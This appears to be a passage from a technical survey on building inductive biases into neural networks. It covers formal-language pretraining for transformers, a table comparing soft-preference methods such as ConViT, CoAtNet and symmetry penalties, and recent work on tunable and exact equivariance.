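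Hu and colleagues found that the most useful formal languages to train on before natural language contain dependencies like those in natural language and are simple enough for a transformer to compute. A model with a billion parameters, trained first on a formal language and then on about 1.6 billion tokens of text, reached the same loss as a model trained only on text with a 33% smaller token budget, and it generalised better on grammar. Attention heads that formed during the formal-language training remained important for grammar after the training on text.

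That is very little text for a model of this size, and the saving might shrink with more text. *Logic Before Language* (2026), which uses formal logical derivations instead, notes that earlier studies often trained at relatively small scales. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes pretraining in general as a soft inductive bias for later training. However, the designer has little direct control over which bias the model acquires.

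### Choosing the strength of the preference

| Method | What the designer must know | What sets the strength | If the assumption is wrong | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual pathways | how every input and output transforms | two penalty weights | the unconstrained layer can compensate, given enough data | extra layers; three times the training time in one test |
| ConViT | how the patches are arranged | starting weights, then learned gates | heads can switch to content | up to half the speed |
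| Learned masks | how the patches are arranged | starting mask, then training | training has to reshape the mask | a small mask in each layer |
| CoAtNet | where convolution is enough | number of convolutional stages | those stages stay convolutional | comparing several layouts |
| Distillation | which teacher has a suitable bias | weight on the teacher's labels | the student may copy the teacher's mistakes | training and running the teacher |
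| Symmetry penalty | the relevant transformations | penalty weight | the penalty pulls towards worse predictions | from almost nothing to several extra passes |
| Formal languages | which artificial structure resembles the task | amount of formal training | later training has to undo it | extra training examples |

Designers need held-out examples to choose a penalty's weight, because removing the penalty never worsens the best achievable fit to the training data. A poorly chosen weight can cancel the penalty's benefit. ConViT learns its gate values during training, which avoids a separate search, but nothing keeps them at a useful level if the model can fit the training data without the gates.

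Newer methods make the choice easier. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) provides a setting that ranges from fully equivariant to unconstrained. At comparable accuracy, its networks broke the symmetry less than networks with residual pathways. In *Symmetry Fingerprinting with Geometric Learnable Invariants Transformers*, Smets, Bellaard and Wils (2026) let the designer list several candidate symmetries. Their network becomes equivariant only to those that suit the training data, and the designer can then see which symmetries it learned and how strongly.

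But a soft preference doesn't provide the guarantee of a hard constraint. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) proves that if the world and the model share a symmetry exactly, the model's prediction error is the same in every orientation, even if it trained on only a few. In Wang's small experiments, augmentation and a partly equivariant network came close to equal error across orientations but never reached it. The guarantee doesn't limit the size of the error, though. In one of the three-dimensional tests, the equivariant model's error was the same in every orientation but still 43% of the error from predicting no change at all.
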